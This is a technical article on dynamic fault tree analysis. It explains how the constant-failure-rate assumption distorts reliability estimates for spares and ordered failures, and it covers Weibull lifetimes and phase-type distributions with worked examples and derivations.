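# Non-exponential failure times in dynamic fault trees: phase-type and semi-Markov models

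## Dynamic fault trees and their solution as Markov chains

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. Engineers at Bell Labs developed the method in the early 1960s while analysing a ballistic missile, and it has since spread to aircraft, nuclear power, cars and process plants. Dynamic fault trees also represent the order in which components fail and spare parts that stand idle until another part breaks. Analysts usually find the probability that such a system fails within a given time by translating the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain, a process that jumps between states at rates that depend only on the current state.

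The ordinary translation into a Markov chain assumes that each component's failure rate does not depend on its age. For many components, it does. Bearings wear out, and electronics often fail early from manufacturing defects. Reliability engineers have two main ways to relax the assumption: phase-type distributions, which build a lifetime out of several exponential stages, and semi-Markov processes, which allow any distribution for the time spent in a state. The assumption is also doubtful for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task step by step, because their chance of failing may change during a run.

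### Events and gates

The leaves of the tree are its basic events, each the failure of one component. The root is the top event, the system failure under study. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An AND gate fails when all of its inputs have failed, and an OR gate fails when at least one has. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of more than 150 papers, uses the example of a computer with one bus and two redundant processing units. The bus failure is an input to an OR gate near the top, since it alone stops the computer. The failures of the two units are inputs to an AND gate, since either unit can keep working without the other.

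If the basic events are independent, the failure probability of an AND gate is the product of its inputs' failure probabilities, and that of an OR gate is 1 minus the product of its inputs' survival probabilities. For example, an AND gate whose three inputs have failure probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 fails with probability 0.012. An OR gate that joins this gate to another component with failure probability 0.1 then fails with probability 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108. For a tree with only AND and OR gates, an analyst can take any lifetime distribution, work out each component's probability of failing by time t, and apply the same rules. Non-exponential lifetimes become difficult to handle only when the tree must account for failure order and spares.

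Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992), in *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, set out the gates that made fault trees dynamic. One of their motivating cases is a system with an active unit, a standby unit and a switch that brings the standby into service. If the switch breaks after the active unit has failed, the system keeps working because the standby is already running. If the switch breaks first, the system fails when the active unit does. The priority-AND gate models this with the switch as its left input and the active unit as its right, because it fails only if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. Oddly, making the right-hand input less reliable can make the gate more reliable, because that input then more often fails before the left-hand one.

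A spare gate has one primary input and one or more spares. When the primary fails, the first available spare takes over, and the gate fails once no spare remains. Several gates may share a spare, but only one can claim it. In a heart-assist device that Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues, in *DFTCalc*, use as an example, two pumps share a single reserve pump. What happens to a spare while it waits depends on its dormancy factor α, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its normal failure rate:

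- A cold spare has α = 0. It cannot fail, and does not age, until it starts work. An unpowered processor is the usual example.
- A warm spare has α between 0 and 1, like a spare tyre, which deteriorates in the boot but more slowly than the tyres on the road.
- A hot spare has α = 1. It runs alongside the primary and fails just as readily.

The choice between running spares and leaving them unpowered matters in practice, though not always by much. Dugan and colleagues modelled a parallel computer with four groups of three processors and one spare processor per group. Over a ten-hour mission, the computed probability of system failure was about a third lower with unpowered spares than with running ones.

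The functional dependency gate has a trigger and a set of dependent events, which all occur immediately when the trigger does. In the same parallel computer, four processors reach the others through one network element, so all four are lost if that element fails. Only this gate can make a cold spare unavailable before it is switched on. In *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019), the dependent components instead become inaccessible without failing, and become accessible again once the trigger is repaired. This difference has no effect on the systems without repair considered here.

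### Lifetimes and hazard rates

Let T be the time at which a component fails. Its lifetime distribution F(t) is the probability that T is at most t. The density f(t) is the derivative of F(t), and the reliability R(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that the component is still working at t. The hazard rate is

h(t) = f(t) / R(t).

For a component that has survived to t, the probability of failing in the next short interval dt is about h(t)dt. The density instead measures how likely a new component is to fail around time t. A very old component may have a high hazard rate and a tiny density, because few components survive that long. The hazard rate at every age determines the reliability, since R(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the integral of the hazard rate from 0 to t.

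Most of what follows uses three families of distributions. In the table, Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution, and z = (ln t − μ)/σ.

| Distribution | F(t) | Hazard rate h(t) | How the hazard rate moves with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate λ | 1 − exp(−λt) | λ | constant |
| Weibull, shape k, scale η | 1 − exp(−(t/η)^k) | (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1) | falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
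| Lognormal, parameters μ and σ | Φ(z) | φ(z) / (σt(1 − Φ(z))) | starts at zero, climbs to a peak, then falls |

The exponential distribution, with mean 1/λ, suits failures with external causes, such as accidents and power surges, that affect old and new components alike. It is the only continuous distribution that is memoryless, meaning that a component that has survived to any age s will survive a further time t with probability exp(−λt), the same as a new component.

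The Weibull distribution is the usual model for failures that depend on age. With scale η and shape k, its mean is ηΓ(1 + 1/k), where Γ is the gamma function. A shape below 1 describes a population with early defects, where the failure rate falls as the weak units fail first, and a shape above 1 describes wear-out. PTC's *Weibull Distribution*, a guide from a vendor of reliability software, gives electronics as an example of early defects and bearings and filters as examples of wear-out.

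A lifetime is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Lifetimes follow this distribution when damage grows in proportion to the damage already present, as in a fatigue crack. Minitab's *Weibull distribution in reliability analysis* recommends the lognormal over the Weibull for chemical degradation such as corrosion in semiconductors. Engineers also use the lognormal for repair times, which are mostly short but occasionally long. Monti and colleagues list human response times among the delays that need a distribution with memory.

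### From tree to chain

A continuous-time Markov chain has a list of states and, for each pair of different states i and j, a constant rate q_ij. If the process is in state i, it jumps to j within the next short interval dt with probability of about q_ij dt, however long it has already been in i. The generator matrix Q holds these rates, with q_ij in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is minus the sum of the other entries in its row, so every row adds up to zero. Write p(t) for the row vector whose entries are the probabilities of being in each state at time t. Then

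p′(t) = p(t)Q.

Each column of this equation gives the rate of change of one state's probability, which is the flow in from other states minus the flow out. The exact solution is p(t) = p(0)exp(Qt), where exp(Qt) is a matrix exponential. For all but small trees, programs solve the differential equations numerically, as *A Hybrid Modular Approach for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Kabir, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2020) describes.

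To turn a tree into a chain, one starts from the state in which every component works and lists the components that could fail next. Each possible failure is a jump to a new state, at that component's failure rate. One then applies the gates to see whether a spare takes over, whether dependent events follow and whether the top event has occurred, and repeats the procedure from every new state. A state is therefore a list of the failed components and, where a gate requires it, the order in which they failed.

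Take a spare gate with two identical components. Each fails at rate λ in use, and the spare fails at rate αλ while dormant. In state 0 the primary runs and the spare waits. If the primary fails, at rate λ, the spare takes over. If the spare fails first, at rate αλ, the primary runs on with nothing behind it. These two outcomes have the same future, a single component running at rate λ, so one state can stand for both. Call it state 1. From there the only possible jump, at rate λ, leads to the failed state F, which is absorbing: no rate leads out of it. The two routes from state 0 to state 1 add up to a rate of (1 + α)λ, and the generator matrix is

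| | to 0 | to 1 | to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | −(1 + α)λ | (1 + α)λ | 0 |
| from 1 | 0 | −λ | λ |
| from F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Written out column by column, p′ = pQ becomes

p₀′ = −(1 + α)λp₀

p₁′ = (1 + α)λp₀ − λp₁

p_F′ = λp₁

with p₀ = 1 and the others zero at the start. The probability that the system has failed by time t is the probability of being in state F at time t. For a cold spare the equations give p₀ = exp(−λt) and p₁ = λt exp(−λt), so that

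p_F(t) = 1 − (1 + λt)exp(−λt).

For a hot spare, p_F(t) = (1 − exp(−λt))². This is the product rule for an AND gate, which applies because both components run from the beginning. Dugan and colleagues used a processor failure rate of 0.00011 per hour and a ten-hour mission. With these values, the hot pair has a failure probability of about 1.2 in a million, and the cold pair about half that.

This derivation depends on λ being constant. Whether the primary fails after 5 hours or 5,000, the chain enters state 1 and continues at the same rate. For a hot spare, which has been running all along, this is valid only because a component with an exponentially distributed lifetime is as good as new after surviving 5,000 hours. Arnold and colleagues rely on the same property when they let the components of a large tree evolve in parallel. If two exponential delays run in parallel and one ends, the remaining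 time of the other is still exponential with the same rate. Dugan and colleagues list the constant hazard rate among their assumptions and leave systems that violate it to "more sophisticated techniques".

The other limit is the size of the chain. A tree with n components can have 2ⁿ combinations of failures, and the chain needs more states if order matters. For the parallel computer with cold spares, Dugan and colleagues had 225 states when they cut the chain off after two component failures and 2,301 when they cut it off after three. The run time on a workstation of the day rose from 99 seconds to 5,055 seconds. According to Katoen and Stoelinga's *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*, realistic trees can lead to millions or even billions of states.

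Current programs limit the number of states in several ways. The program described in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) merges symmetric states, as the example above did by hand. It can also compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds after building only part of the chain. Commercial software may translate only the parts of a tree that need it. In PTC's *Dynamic Gate Calculations*, only independent subtrees with a dynamic gate become Markov models. These reductions matter for ageing components because the obvious way to represent age in a Markov chain is to add states.

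### The 1,000-hour pair

The methods can all be compared on the same small example, the 1,000-hour pair. It consists of two identical, independent components whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 1,000 hours. The scale is then η = 1,000/Γ(1.5), or about 1,128 hours, and the reliability of one component is exp(−(t/1,128)²). Its hazard rate rises linearly from zero, reaching about 0.00016 per hour at an age of 100 hours and 0.0016 at 1,000. The components therefore wear out moderately, with no sudden end of life. The pair comes in two arrangements.

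In the first, one component is a cold spare for the other, so the system's lifetime is the sum of the two component lifetimes. The spare starts to age only when the first component fails. If that happens at 900 hours, then at 1,500 hours the spare has an age of 600 hours and a hazard rate of about 0.0009 per hour, compared with 0.0024 for a component in use since the start.

In the second arrangement, both components run from the start, and the system fails once both have failed. This is an ordinary AND gate, or equivalently a hot spare. Both components are always the same age as the system, so the product rule applies for any lifetime distribution. No such rule covers the cold pair, and the three-state chain uses a constant failure rate λ even though the component's hazard rate rises with use.

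## What the memoryless assumption does to the result

### Where the chain relies on the property

An exponential lifetime with rate λ exceeds t with probability exp(−λt). If a component has already survived to age s, the probability that it survives a further time t is

P(T > s + t | T > s) = exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs) = exp(−λt).

The age s cancels, which proves the memoryless property. Conversely, if age never matters, then R(s + t) = R(s)R(t) for all s and t. Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives R′(s) = R′(0)R(s). The only solution with R(0) = 1 is R(s) = exp(−λs), where λ = −R′(0).

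With a Weibull shape of 2, the same ratio is exp(−((s + t)² − s²)/η²), so the age s does not cancel. A component from the 1,000-hour pair fails in its first 100 hours with probability 0.0078. If it survives to 1,000 hours, it fails in the next 100 with probability 0.152. An exponential distribution with the same mean gives 0.095 at both ages.

When two components run together and one fails, the chain gives the survivor the same failure rate whatever its age, which is correct only if its lifetime is memoryless. If the survivor ages, its failure rate depends on its age, which the state does not include. A cold spare is always new when it takes over, so the error in that case comes only from ageing within each state.

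In *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*, Andrews and Tolo separate the requirement that the future depend only on the present state from the requirement that transition rates stay constant over time. An analyst can drop the second requirement by letting every rate vary with system time. That is enough for ageing components that all start together, since each is as old as the system. It doesn't work for cold and warm spares. Bavuso explains in *Aerospace Applications of Weibull and Monte Carlo Simulation with Importance Sampling* that such a system needs several clocks, one that starts with the mission and another that starts when each spare comes into full use. NASA's HARP program could therefore handle Weibull components with hot spares but not with cold ones.

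### Why static trees do not need it

A tree with only AND and OR gates and independent components can take any lifetime distribution, because the calculation depends only on F(t), each component's probability of having failed by the mission time t.

This remains true when one component feeds several gates, although the simple product rules then fail. Andrews and Tolo use a small tree whose top event requires both "A or C" and "B or C". Multiplying the two gates' probabilities would count C twice. The remedy is to split on C. If C has failed, the system has failed; if C works, both A and B must fail. With q for each component's failure probability at time t, the answer is

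q_C + (1 − q_C)q_A q_B.

A binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one component at a time, organises this splitting for large trees. In *BDDs Strike Back*, Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) use these diagrams for static trees whose components have any lifetime distribution, but restrict dynamic trees to exponential components. Like PTC's software, their program builds Markov chains only for independent dynamic subtrees. It then replaces each subtree with a single basic event that has the resulting probability.

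Analysing a dynamic gate requires the whole lifetime distribution of its inputs up to the end of the mission, not just the value of F(t) at that time. A priority-AND gate depends on which input failed first, and a cold spare gate depends on when the primary failed, since this determines how long the spare must last. The same requirement applies to a subtree that feeds a dynamic model. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) gives such a subtree an exponential lifetime if its computed failure rate is constant, and otherwise uses a curve interpolated through its failure probabilities at a series of times.

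Simulation can handle any distribution, because the program only has to draw failure times and work out their effects. But it needs many runs when failures are rare. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019) note in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* that a highly reliable system may need millions. If a system fails in one mission out of 100,000, a million runs contain only about ten failures. Numerical methods avoid sampling error, but Budde and colleagues describe them as mostly limited to exponential lifetimes and combinations of exponentials.

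### The error on the 1,000-hour pair

An analyst who knows only that the mean life is 1,000 hours would set λ = 0.001 per hour. The Weibull formula and the product rule directly give the correct probabilities for one component and for two running together, but the probability for the cold spare is harder to calculate.

The cold pair survives to time t in one of two ways. Either the first component lasts beyond t, or it fails at some earlier time u and the spare lasts at least t − u more. The probability of survival is therefore R(t) plus the integral of f(u)R(t − u) over u from 0 to t. With time measured in units of the scale, so that x = t/η, the integrand is 2u exp(−u² − (x − u)²). Completing the square,

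u² + (x − u)² = 2(u − x/2)² + x²/2,

turns the integral into a standard one, and the probability that the cold pair has failed is

1 − exp(−x²) − x exp(−x²/2) √(π/2) erf(x/√2),

where erf is the error function, the integral of (2/√π)exp(−v²) from 0 to its argument. For the exponential version, the formula for the three-state chain applies with λt = 0.1 and λt = 1. The table gives the resulting failure probabilities.

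| System | Time (hours) | Weibull, shape 2 | Exponential, same mean | Exponential ÷ Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 100 | 0.00782 | 0.0952 | 12 |
| One component | 1,000 | 0.544 | 0.632 | 1.2 |
| Both running | 100 | 0.0000612 | 0.00906 | 148 |
| Both running | 1,000 | 0.296 | 0.400 | 1.35 |
| Cold spare | 100 | 0.0000102 | 0.00468 | 457 |
| Cold spare | 1,000 | 0.0757 | 0.264 | 3.5 |

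Redundancy makes the error worse. Running two components together squares the factor of 12. The error is even larger for the cold pair, which fails within 100 hours only if the two lifetimes add up to less than that, so at least one must be under 50 hours. A rising hazard rate makes such short lifetimes very rare.

The relative error also grows as missions get shorter. Early in life, the failure probability of an exponential component grows in proportion to t, and that of a Weibull component with shape 2 grows in proportion to t². For a 10-hour mission, the exponential model overstates the cold pair's failure probability by a factor of about 48,000. Highly reliable systems usually have missions much shorter than the mean life of their parts, and an exponential matched on the mean is least accurate for such missions.

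Most of this error comes from matching the mean, and an analyst who knows the component's failure probability at the mission time can remove much of it. Setting λ to 0.0000785 per hour gives one component the correct probability of 0.00782 at 100 hours. The result for two components running together is then also exact, as it must be in a static tree. The result for the cold pair is 0.0000307, which is still three times too high. The remaining error comes from the shape of the lifetime curve before 100 hours, which no single rate can reproduce.

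The assumption also affects the comparison between designs. Leaving the spare unpowered roughly halves the probability of failure within 100 hours with exponential components, but cuts it to a sixth with the Weibull components. An engineer who used the exponential figures to weigh a cold spare against the cost of a switch would therefore undervalue the spare.

### Early failures and the order of failure

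For components that wear out, the exponential model overestimates the probability of failure over short missions and underestimates it over longer ones, so it is not always a safe approximation. For one component, the exponential and Weibull curves cross at 1,273 hours. By 2,000 hours, the probability of failure is 0.957 under the Weibull model and 0.865 under the exponential.

If the hazard rate falls with age, the exponential model makes the dangerous error early in life, when it underestimates the probability of failure. A Weibull component with shape 0.5 and a mean of 1,000 hours has a scale of 500 hours, and its probability of failing within 100 hours is 1 − exp(−√0.2), or 0.361. The exponential figure is still 0.095. For two such components running together, the probability that both fail within 100 hours is 0.130, but the exponential model gives 0.009. The exponential model continues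 to underestimate the failure probability until 2,000 hours. The mean is 1,000 hours despite the many early failures because a few components last very long.

The assumption also distorts the order of failures. Suppose components A and B have the same Weibull shape k, and A has twice the scale of B, and so twice the mean life. At any common age, A's hazard rate is 1/2^k times B's. Whenever the first failure happens, the probability that A is the one to fail is its share of the combined hazard rate:

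P(A fails first) = 1 / (1 + 2^k).

The probability that A fails before B is 1/3 with shape 1, the exponential case. With shape 3 it is 1/9, because wear-out concentrates each lifetime around its mean and makes A less likely to fail first. With shape 0.5 it is 0.41. A priority-AND gate with A on the left and B on the right eventually fails with the same probability, so replacing components of shape 3 with exponentials triples that probability. This error remains however long the mission lasts, whereas the error for a single component disappears once the mission is long enough for failure to be certain.

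### Published comparisons

The clearest published comparison for a dynamic tree concerns a spacecraft control system. NASA engineers had concluded from constant failure rates that existing guidance, navigation and control systems were too unreliable for a crewed mission to Mars, but spacecraft data increasingly suggested that failure rates fall with age. Boyd and Bavuso therefore simulated a proposed control system, a network of computers linked as a three-dimensional cube. *Simulation Modeling for Long Duration Spacecraft Control Systems* describes their method. Bavuso later summarised the results for a ten-year mission, which required a failure probability below 50%.

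| Spares | Constant failure rates | Weibull, shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 63% | 0.078% |
| Cold | 57% | 0.079% |

On these figures, the mission's feasibility depends on the assumption. Here the exponential model gives the more pessimistic result, whereas in the shape-0.5 example above it was too optimistic. The direction changes because Bavuso matched the two models' failure rates at the start of the mission, so the Weibull rate was lower than the constant one from then on. A Weibull hazard rate with shape 0.5 is infinite at age zero, so the match has to be at some slightly later age. Matching at one hour, for example, would turn a component with a mean life of 100,000 hours into one with a mean life of 5 billion hours. Much of the eight-hundredfold improvement must therefore come from assuming far longer-lived components. Bavuso presents the improvement as a potential gain and leaves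 open whether matching the initial rates is reasonable.

This objection applies less to the comparison between hot and cold spares, because it holds the lifetime distribution fixed. Replacing hot spares with cold ones lowers the failure probability by six percentage points when failure rates are constant, but makes almost no difference when they fall with age. (Bavuso describes the cold result as a 1% improvement, although it is slightly worse in the printed figures.) In some other runs, cold spares gave a clearly higher failure probability than hot ones. According to Bavuso, this is because a cold spare enters service at the age when its failure rate is highest, while a hot spare has been running all along and is past its early failures.

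When failure rates fall with age, a system can be less reliable with a cold spare than with a hot one. This cannot happen in a system of two components where one is enough, because the sum of two lifetimes is never shorter than the longer of them. It can happen when several units must work at once. If a system needs two processors and has one spare, then after the first failure it depends on two processors that have already been running if the spare was hot, but on one of those and one new processor if the spare was cold. Treating spares as cold is guaranteed to give an optimistic bound when failure rates are constant, but not when they fall.

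Other published results are harder to use. Aslansefat (2020) solved a tree with a priority-AND gate and ten exponential basic events, and found a failure probability of 0.363 at 1,000 hours. In a second version, three of the events had Weibull lifetimes, but their means were very different from those of the exponentials they replaced. A difference between the two versions therefore reflects the change in mean as well as shape.

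### When the exponential can be kept

The usual argument for the exponential distribution is lack of data. *Reliability and fault tolerance in the European ADS project* (2013), a review for a nuclear reactor driven by a particle accelerator, describes it as the most commonly used distribution even where it does not really apply, and notes that the mean alone specifies it. Ten observed failures give an exponential mean with a standard error of about a third, but little information about a Weibull shape. The argument is sound if the failures come from the same range of ages as the mission, because the estimated rate is then roughly right for that period. The remaining error is of the kind seen above, a factor of three for the cold pair at 100 hours. If the mean comes from tests run until the components wore out and the mission is short, the error can be a factor of hundreds.

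Replacement gives a better reason to assume a constant failure rate. Suppose a machine has run for years and an engineer fits a new component after every failure. At a randomly chosen moment, the current component may have any age. For the Weibull component with mean 1,000 hours, the probability of a failure within the next 100 hours is 0.0997, close to the exponential's 0.0952 and far from the 0.0078 for a component known to be new. Because the component's age is unknown, failures occur at an almost constant rate of one per mean life.

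*Reliability Indices*, by Frattini, Bovenzi and colleagues, models two parallel processors with Weibull lifetimes of shape 2.1 and scale 1.02 years. One processor failure in ten brings the system down at once. After any other failure the second processor carries on alone, and the system fails if that one also breaks before the repair is finished. In simulation, the mean system life is 4.62 years if each repair makes the processor as good as new, but 1.81 years if the processor returns to service at its old age. Solving the same model with a constant failure rate of equal mean, and the published repair rate of 0.333 per day, gives about 4.2 years under either repair policy, because a component with a constant failure rate does not age. This is a fair approximation for the first policy but more than double the simulated mean for the second.

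The components' ages must also be unrelated. Two pumps installed on the same day will approach wear-out together, and averaging over a large population of pumps does not change that for the plant that owns them. Replacing components before they fail also changes the failure rate. If an engineer also replaces each component of the 1,000-hour type when it reaches 500 hours, the long-run rate is about 0.38 failures per 1,000 operating hours instead of 1. A constant rate may still be adequate, but it must be estimated from failures counted under that replacement policy.

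A manufacturer can screen out early defects by running components before delivery so that the weakest fail in the factory. For a Weibull shape of 0.5, the hazard rate falls tenfold between the ages of 1 hour and 100 hours. After 200 hours of screening, it falls by only 18% over the next 100 hours, and a constant rate of about 0.0014 per hour describes that period well. The rate again has to be estimated from screened components, because the overall mean of 1,000 hours would give 0.001 per hour.

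The last reason is the bathtub curve, a hazard rate that falls through early defects, stays flat through middle life and rises with wear-out. A constant rate is correct in the flat part, however the component behaves at other ages, but every component must stay in that part for the whole mission. An unscreened cold spare starts at age zero, on the falling part, even when the rest of the system has long left it.

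## Phase-type distributions: lifetimes built from exponential stages

The three-state chain for a cold spare pair goes from state 0 to state 1 and then to the failed state. The same chain can describe one component that wears out in two stages, from new to worn and from worn to failed. Suppose each stage ends at a constant rate of 0.002 per hour, so the mean life is 1,000 hours. A new component must pass through both stages to fail, so its probability of failing within 100 hours is only 0.018. A component that has survived 1,000 hours is probably worn by then, and its probability of failing in the next 100 hours is 0.127. The two probabilities would be equal for a component with an exponential lifetime.

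The chain is still memoryless, because once a component's stage is known, its remaining lifetime does not depend on its age. But the probability of being in each stage changes with age, so when the stage is unknown, the remaining lifetime can depend on age. A phase-type distribution is the distribution of the time a finite Markov chain of this kind takes to reach its absorbing state. The non-absorbing states are called phases, and the number of phases is the order of the distribution.

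Sometimes the stages have a physical meaning. In *Shock Models with Phase Type Survival and Shock Resistance*, Neuts and Bhattacharjee (1980) consider devices that fail after a random number of shocks. If shocks arrive at a constant rate of 0.002 per hour and the second one destroys the device, the device has the same lifetime distribution as the two-stage component above.

### The formulas for probabilities and moments

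A row vector a and an n × n matrix T specify a phase-type distribution of order n. The vector a contains the probabilities of starting in each phase. The matrix T, which no longer stands for a failure time, is the generator matrix without the row and column of the failed state. Its diagonal entries still include the rate of direct failure from each phase, so a row sums to less than zero if its phase can lead directly to failure.

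The vector a exp(Tt) gives the probability of being in each phase at time t. A component is working if it is in any phase, so its reliability is the sum of these entries. With 1 for a column of ones,

F(t) = 1 − a exp(Tt)1.

For two stages of rate λ, a = (1, 0) and T has the rows (−λ, λ) and (0, −λ). To find the exponential, write T as −λI + λN, where I is the identity matrix and N has a single 1 in its top right corner. Since N² = 0, the series for exp(λNt) stops after two terms, and

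exp(Tt) = exp(−λt)(I + λtN).

Summing the first row and subtracting the total from 1 gives F(t) = 1 − (1 + λt)exp(−λt), the same distribution as for the exponential cold pair.

The mean of a lifetime is the integral of its reliability, and integrating a exp(Tt)1 from zero to infinity gives a(−T)⁻¹1. More generally, as Technion's *Service Time Phase Type* sets out, the rth moment is

r! a(−T)⁻ʳ1.

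With λ = 0.002, the matrix (−T)⁻¹ has the rows (500, 500) and (0, 500). Each row gives the mean hours a component spends in each stage, given the stage it starts in. The row sums, 1,000 and 500, are the mean remaining lives of a new and a worn component. Multiplying (−T)⁻¹ by the column (1,000, 500) gives a column whose first entry is 750,000. The second moment of a new component's lifetime is twice that entry, or 1,500,000, and the variance is 1,500,000 − 1,000², or 500,000. The squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean, is 0.5 here and 1 for any exponential distribution.

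### Families and their hazard rates

Let v = −T1 be the column of exit rates, the rates at which a component in each phase fails directly. The hazard rate is then

h(t) = a exp(Tt)v / a exp(Tt)1.

The hazard rate is an average of the exit rates, weighted by the share of surviving components in each phase. Every exit rate is constant, so the hazard rate changes only because survivors move between phases or because components in some phases fail sooner than the rest. In the two-stage example, the exit rates are 0 and 0.002 per hour, and the hazard rate is 0.00033 per hour at 100 hours and 0.0013 per hour at 1,000 hours.

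The main families differ in the routes they allow through the phases. The table applies to distributions with at least two phases and, for the hyperexponential, at least two different rates.

| Family | Routes | Hazard rate | Squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang | n phases in series, all with rate λ | rises from zero towards λ | 1/n |
| Hypoexponential | phases in series with any rates | rises from zero towards the smallest rate | from 1/n up to 1 |
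| Hyperexponential | a single phase, drawn at random at the start | falls from the average rate towards the smallest | above 1 |
| Coxian | phases in series, with a chance of failing after each | can rise, fall or do both | 1/n or more |
| Acyclic | any routes that never return to a phase | the same range as the Coxian | 1/n or more |

*Phase-type distributions and representations* (Commault and Mocanu, 2003) reports that A. K. Erlang used exponential stages in 1917 to analyse telephone exchanges. David Cox's 1955 paper allowed early exit from the series of stages. Marcel Neuts gave the general definition of phase-type distributions in 1975, which made it possible to analyse more complicated queueing models, according to *An Algorithm for Computing Minimal Coxian Representations*.

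A hyperexponential lifetime has a falling hazard rate even though no individual component improves with age. Suppose that 10% of components are defective, with a constant failure rate of 0.01 per hour, and the rest have a mean life of 1,100 hours, so the overall mean is 1,000 hours. The hazard rate starts at 0.0018 per hour and falls to 0.0009 by 500 hours, because almost all the defective components have failed by then.

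Three Coxian phases are enough to produce a bathtub curve. In one example, a component leaves its first phase at a rate of 0.01 per hour, failing with probability 0.1 and otherwise passing through two more phases in sequence before failing, each with a rate of 0.001 per hour. Its hazard rate starts at 0.001 per hour, falls to about 0.0002 near 280 hours as survivors leave the risky first phase, and rises to 0.00065 by 2,000 hours.

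Commault and Mocanu present a theorem by Cumani (1982) that any acyclic chain has the same lifetime distribution as some Coxian chain with no more phases. This makes the Coxian form attractive for fitting, because a five-phase Coxian chain has nine parameters, while a general five-phase chain has 29.

### What the class can approximate

Phase-type distributions can approximate any distribution of positive lifetimes as closely as one likes. One can show this by dividing the time axis, up to some very late time, into short intervals and moving the probability in each interval to its endpoint, so that the lifetime takes one of finitely many values. One then replaces each value u with an n-phase Erlang distribution of mean u. Its squared coefficient of variation is 1/n, so with enough phases nearly all of its probability lies close to u. The approximation is then a chain that starts by choosing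 one of several Erlang branches at random. *A tractable class of multivariate phase-type distributions for loss modeling* (2021) proves the same result for several lifetimes at once, also with mixtures of Erlangs, and adds that the number of mixture components must be allowed to grow without limit. These mixtures are acyclic, so chains without loops are enough, as Pulungan and Hermanns also point out in *A Construction and Minimization Service for Continuous Probability Distributions*.

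The theorem is of limited use in reliability work because it concerns the absolute error in F(t). An approximation within 0.001 of the true curve everywhere could still be wrong by a factor of 100 for the cold pair, whose probability of failing within 100 hours is about 0.00001. The theorem also does not give the number of phases needed.

Far fewer distributions can be matched exactly. The density of a phase-type distribution must be a finite sum of terms such as tʲ exp(−bt). The slowest-decaying terms cannot oscillate, though others may. The density must also be positive at every time after zero. O'Cinneide proved in 1990 that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, and *A constructive proof of the phase-type characterization theorem* (2015) gives a more direct derivation. The lognormal is not phase-type, and neither is any Weibull distribution with a shape other than 1. A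 lifetime with a guaranteed failure-free period is also excluded, because a chain that can reach failure has some chance of doing so within any interval, however short.

### The lower limit on variability

David Aldous and Larry Shepp proved in 1987 that the squared coefficient of variation is at least 1/n for a distribution with n phases, and that only the Erlang distribution reaches this minimum. According to *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge--Kutta methods* (2026), their proof tracks the mean remaining life of a component as it moves from phase to phase. The variance of the lifetime is the expected sum of the squared changes in this quantity. In the two-stage example, the mean remaining life drops from 1,000 to 500 hours and then to zero, so the variance is 500² + 500² = 500,000, as found above.

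The bound follows from this identity. Let μ be the mean life of a component that starts in a given phase. Its mean remaining life starts at μ and is zero at failure, so the jumps in between have sizes that add up to μ, counting drops as positive. If the component visits no phase twice, it makes at most n jumps, and the squares of n numbers that add up to μ have a sum of at least μ²/n. The sum is smallest when the jumps are all equal, as they are in an Erlang chain. If the component does return to some phases, cutting out the loops leaves a direct route that satisfies the bound, and the extra jumps can only increase the sum. By the identity, the variance is the expected value of this sum, so it is also at least μ²/n. A random starting phase cannot take the variance below the bound, because differences between the phases' mean lives add variance.

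Each component of the 1,000-hour pair has a squared coefficient of variation of 4/π − 1, or 0.273, so matching its mean and variance takes at least four phases. A lifetime whose standard deviation is a tenth of its mean takes at least 100 phases, and no finite number reproduces a fixed delay. Parallel branches do not reduce these minimums. Commault and Mocanu show that the bound for an acyclic chain depends on the number of phases along its longest route, not the total number.

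The number of phases also limits how steeply the density can rise. *Moment Bounds of PH Distributions with Infinite or Finite Support*, by He, Horváth and colleagues, uses the fact that f(t)/tⁿ⁻¹ never increases when f is the density of a phase-type distribution with n phases. Between two times t₁ and t₂, the density can therefore grow by a factor of at most (t₂/t₁)ⁿ⁻¹. If the failure density grows tenfold between 900 and 1,000 hours, the model needs at least 23 phases.

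Matrix-exponential distributions can have a squared coefficient of variation below 1/n because they give up the Markov chain. They use the same kind of formula for F(t) but do not require a to contain probabilities or T to contain rates. *Optimization-Free Concentrated Matrix-Exponentials* (2026) constructs a family of them whose squared coefficient of variation shrinks roughly as 1/n², up to a logarithmic factor. O'Cinneide (1991) had already used a counterexample in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization* to suggest that the bound depends on the Markov property. But without probabilities and rates, the n entries do not correspond to states that an analyst could add to a fault tree's Markov chain.

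### The tail and the start

The hazard rate of a chain eventually levels off, whatever its number of phases n. Among components that survive for a very long time, the share in each phase approaches a fixed value, so their average failure rate approaches a limit, λ. In an acyclic chain, λ is the smallest rate of leaving any reachable phase. For large t, the reliability decays like exp(−λt), possibly multiplied by a power of t. An upper bound from He and colleagues shows that the reliability is at every time at most that of an Erlang distribution with n phases of rate λ.

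The Weibull distribution has a constant hazard rate only when its shape is 1. With shape 2 the hazard rate rises forever, so any phase-type approximation eventually has too many survivors. At 3,000 hours, 1.7% of the two-stage components are still working, compared with 0.085% of the Weibull components with the same mean. For lognormal lifetimes and Weibull lifetimes with a shape below 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, and the approximation has too few very old survivors. *matrixdist* (2021), a software package for fitting such distributions, also offers chains whose rates vary with time, which removes the restriction to exponential tails, but each component then needs its own clock again.

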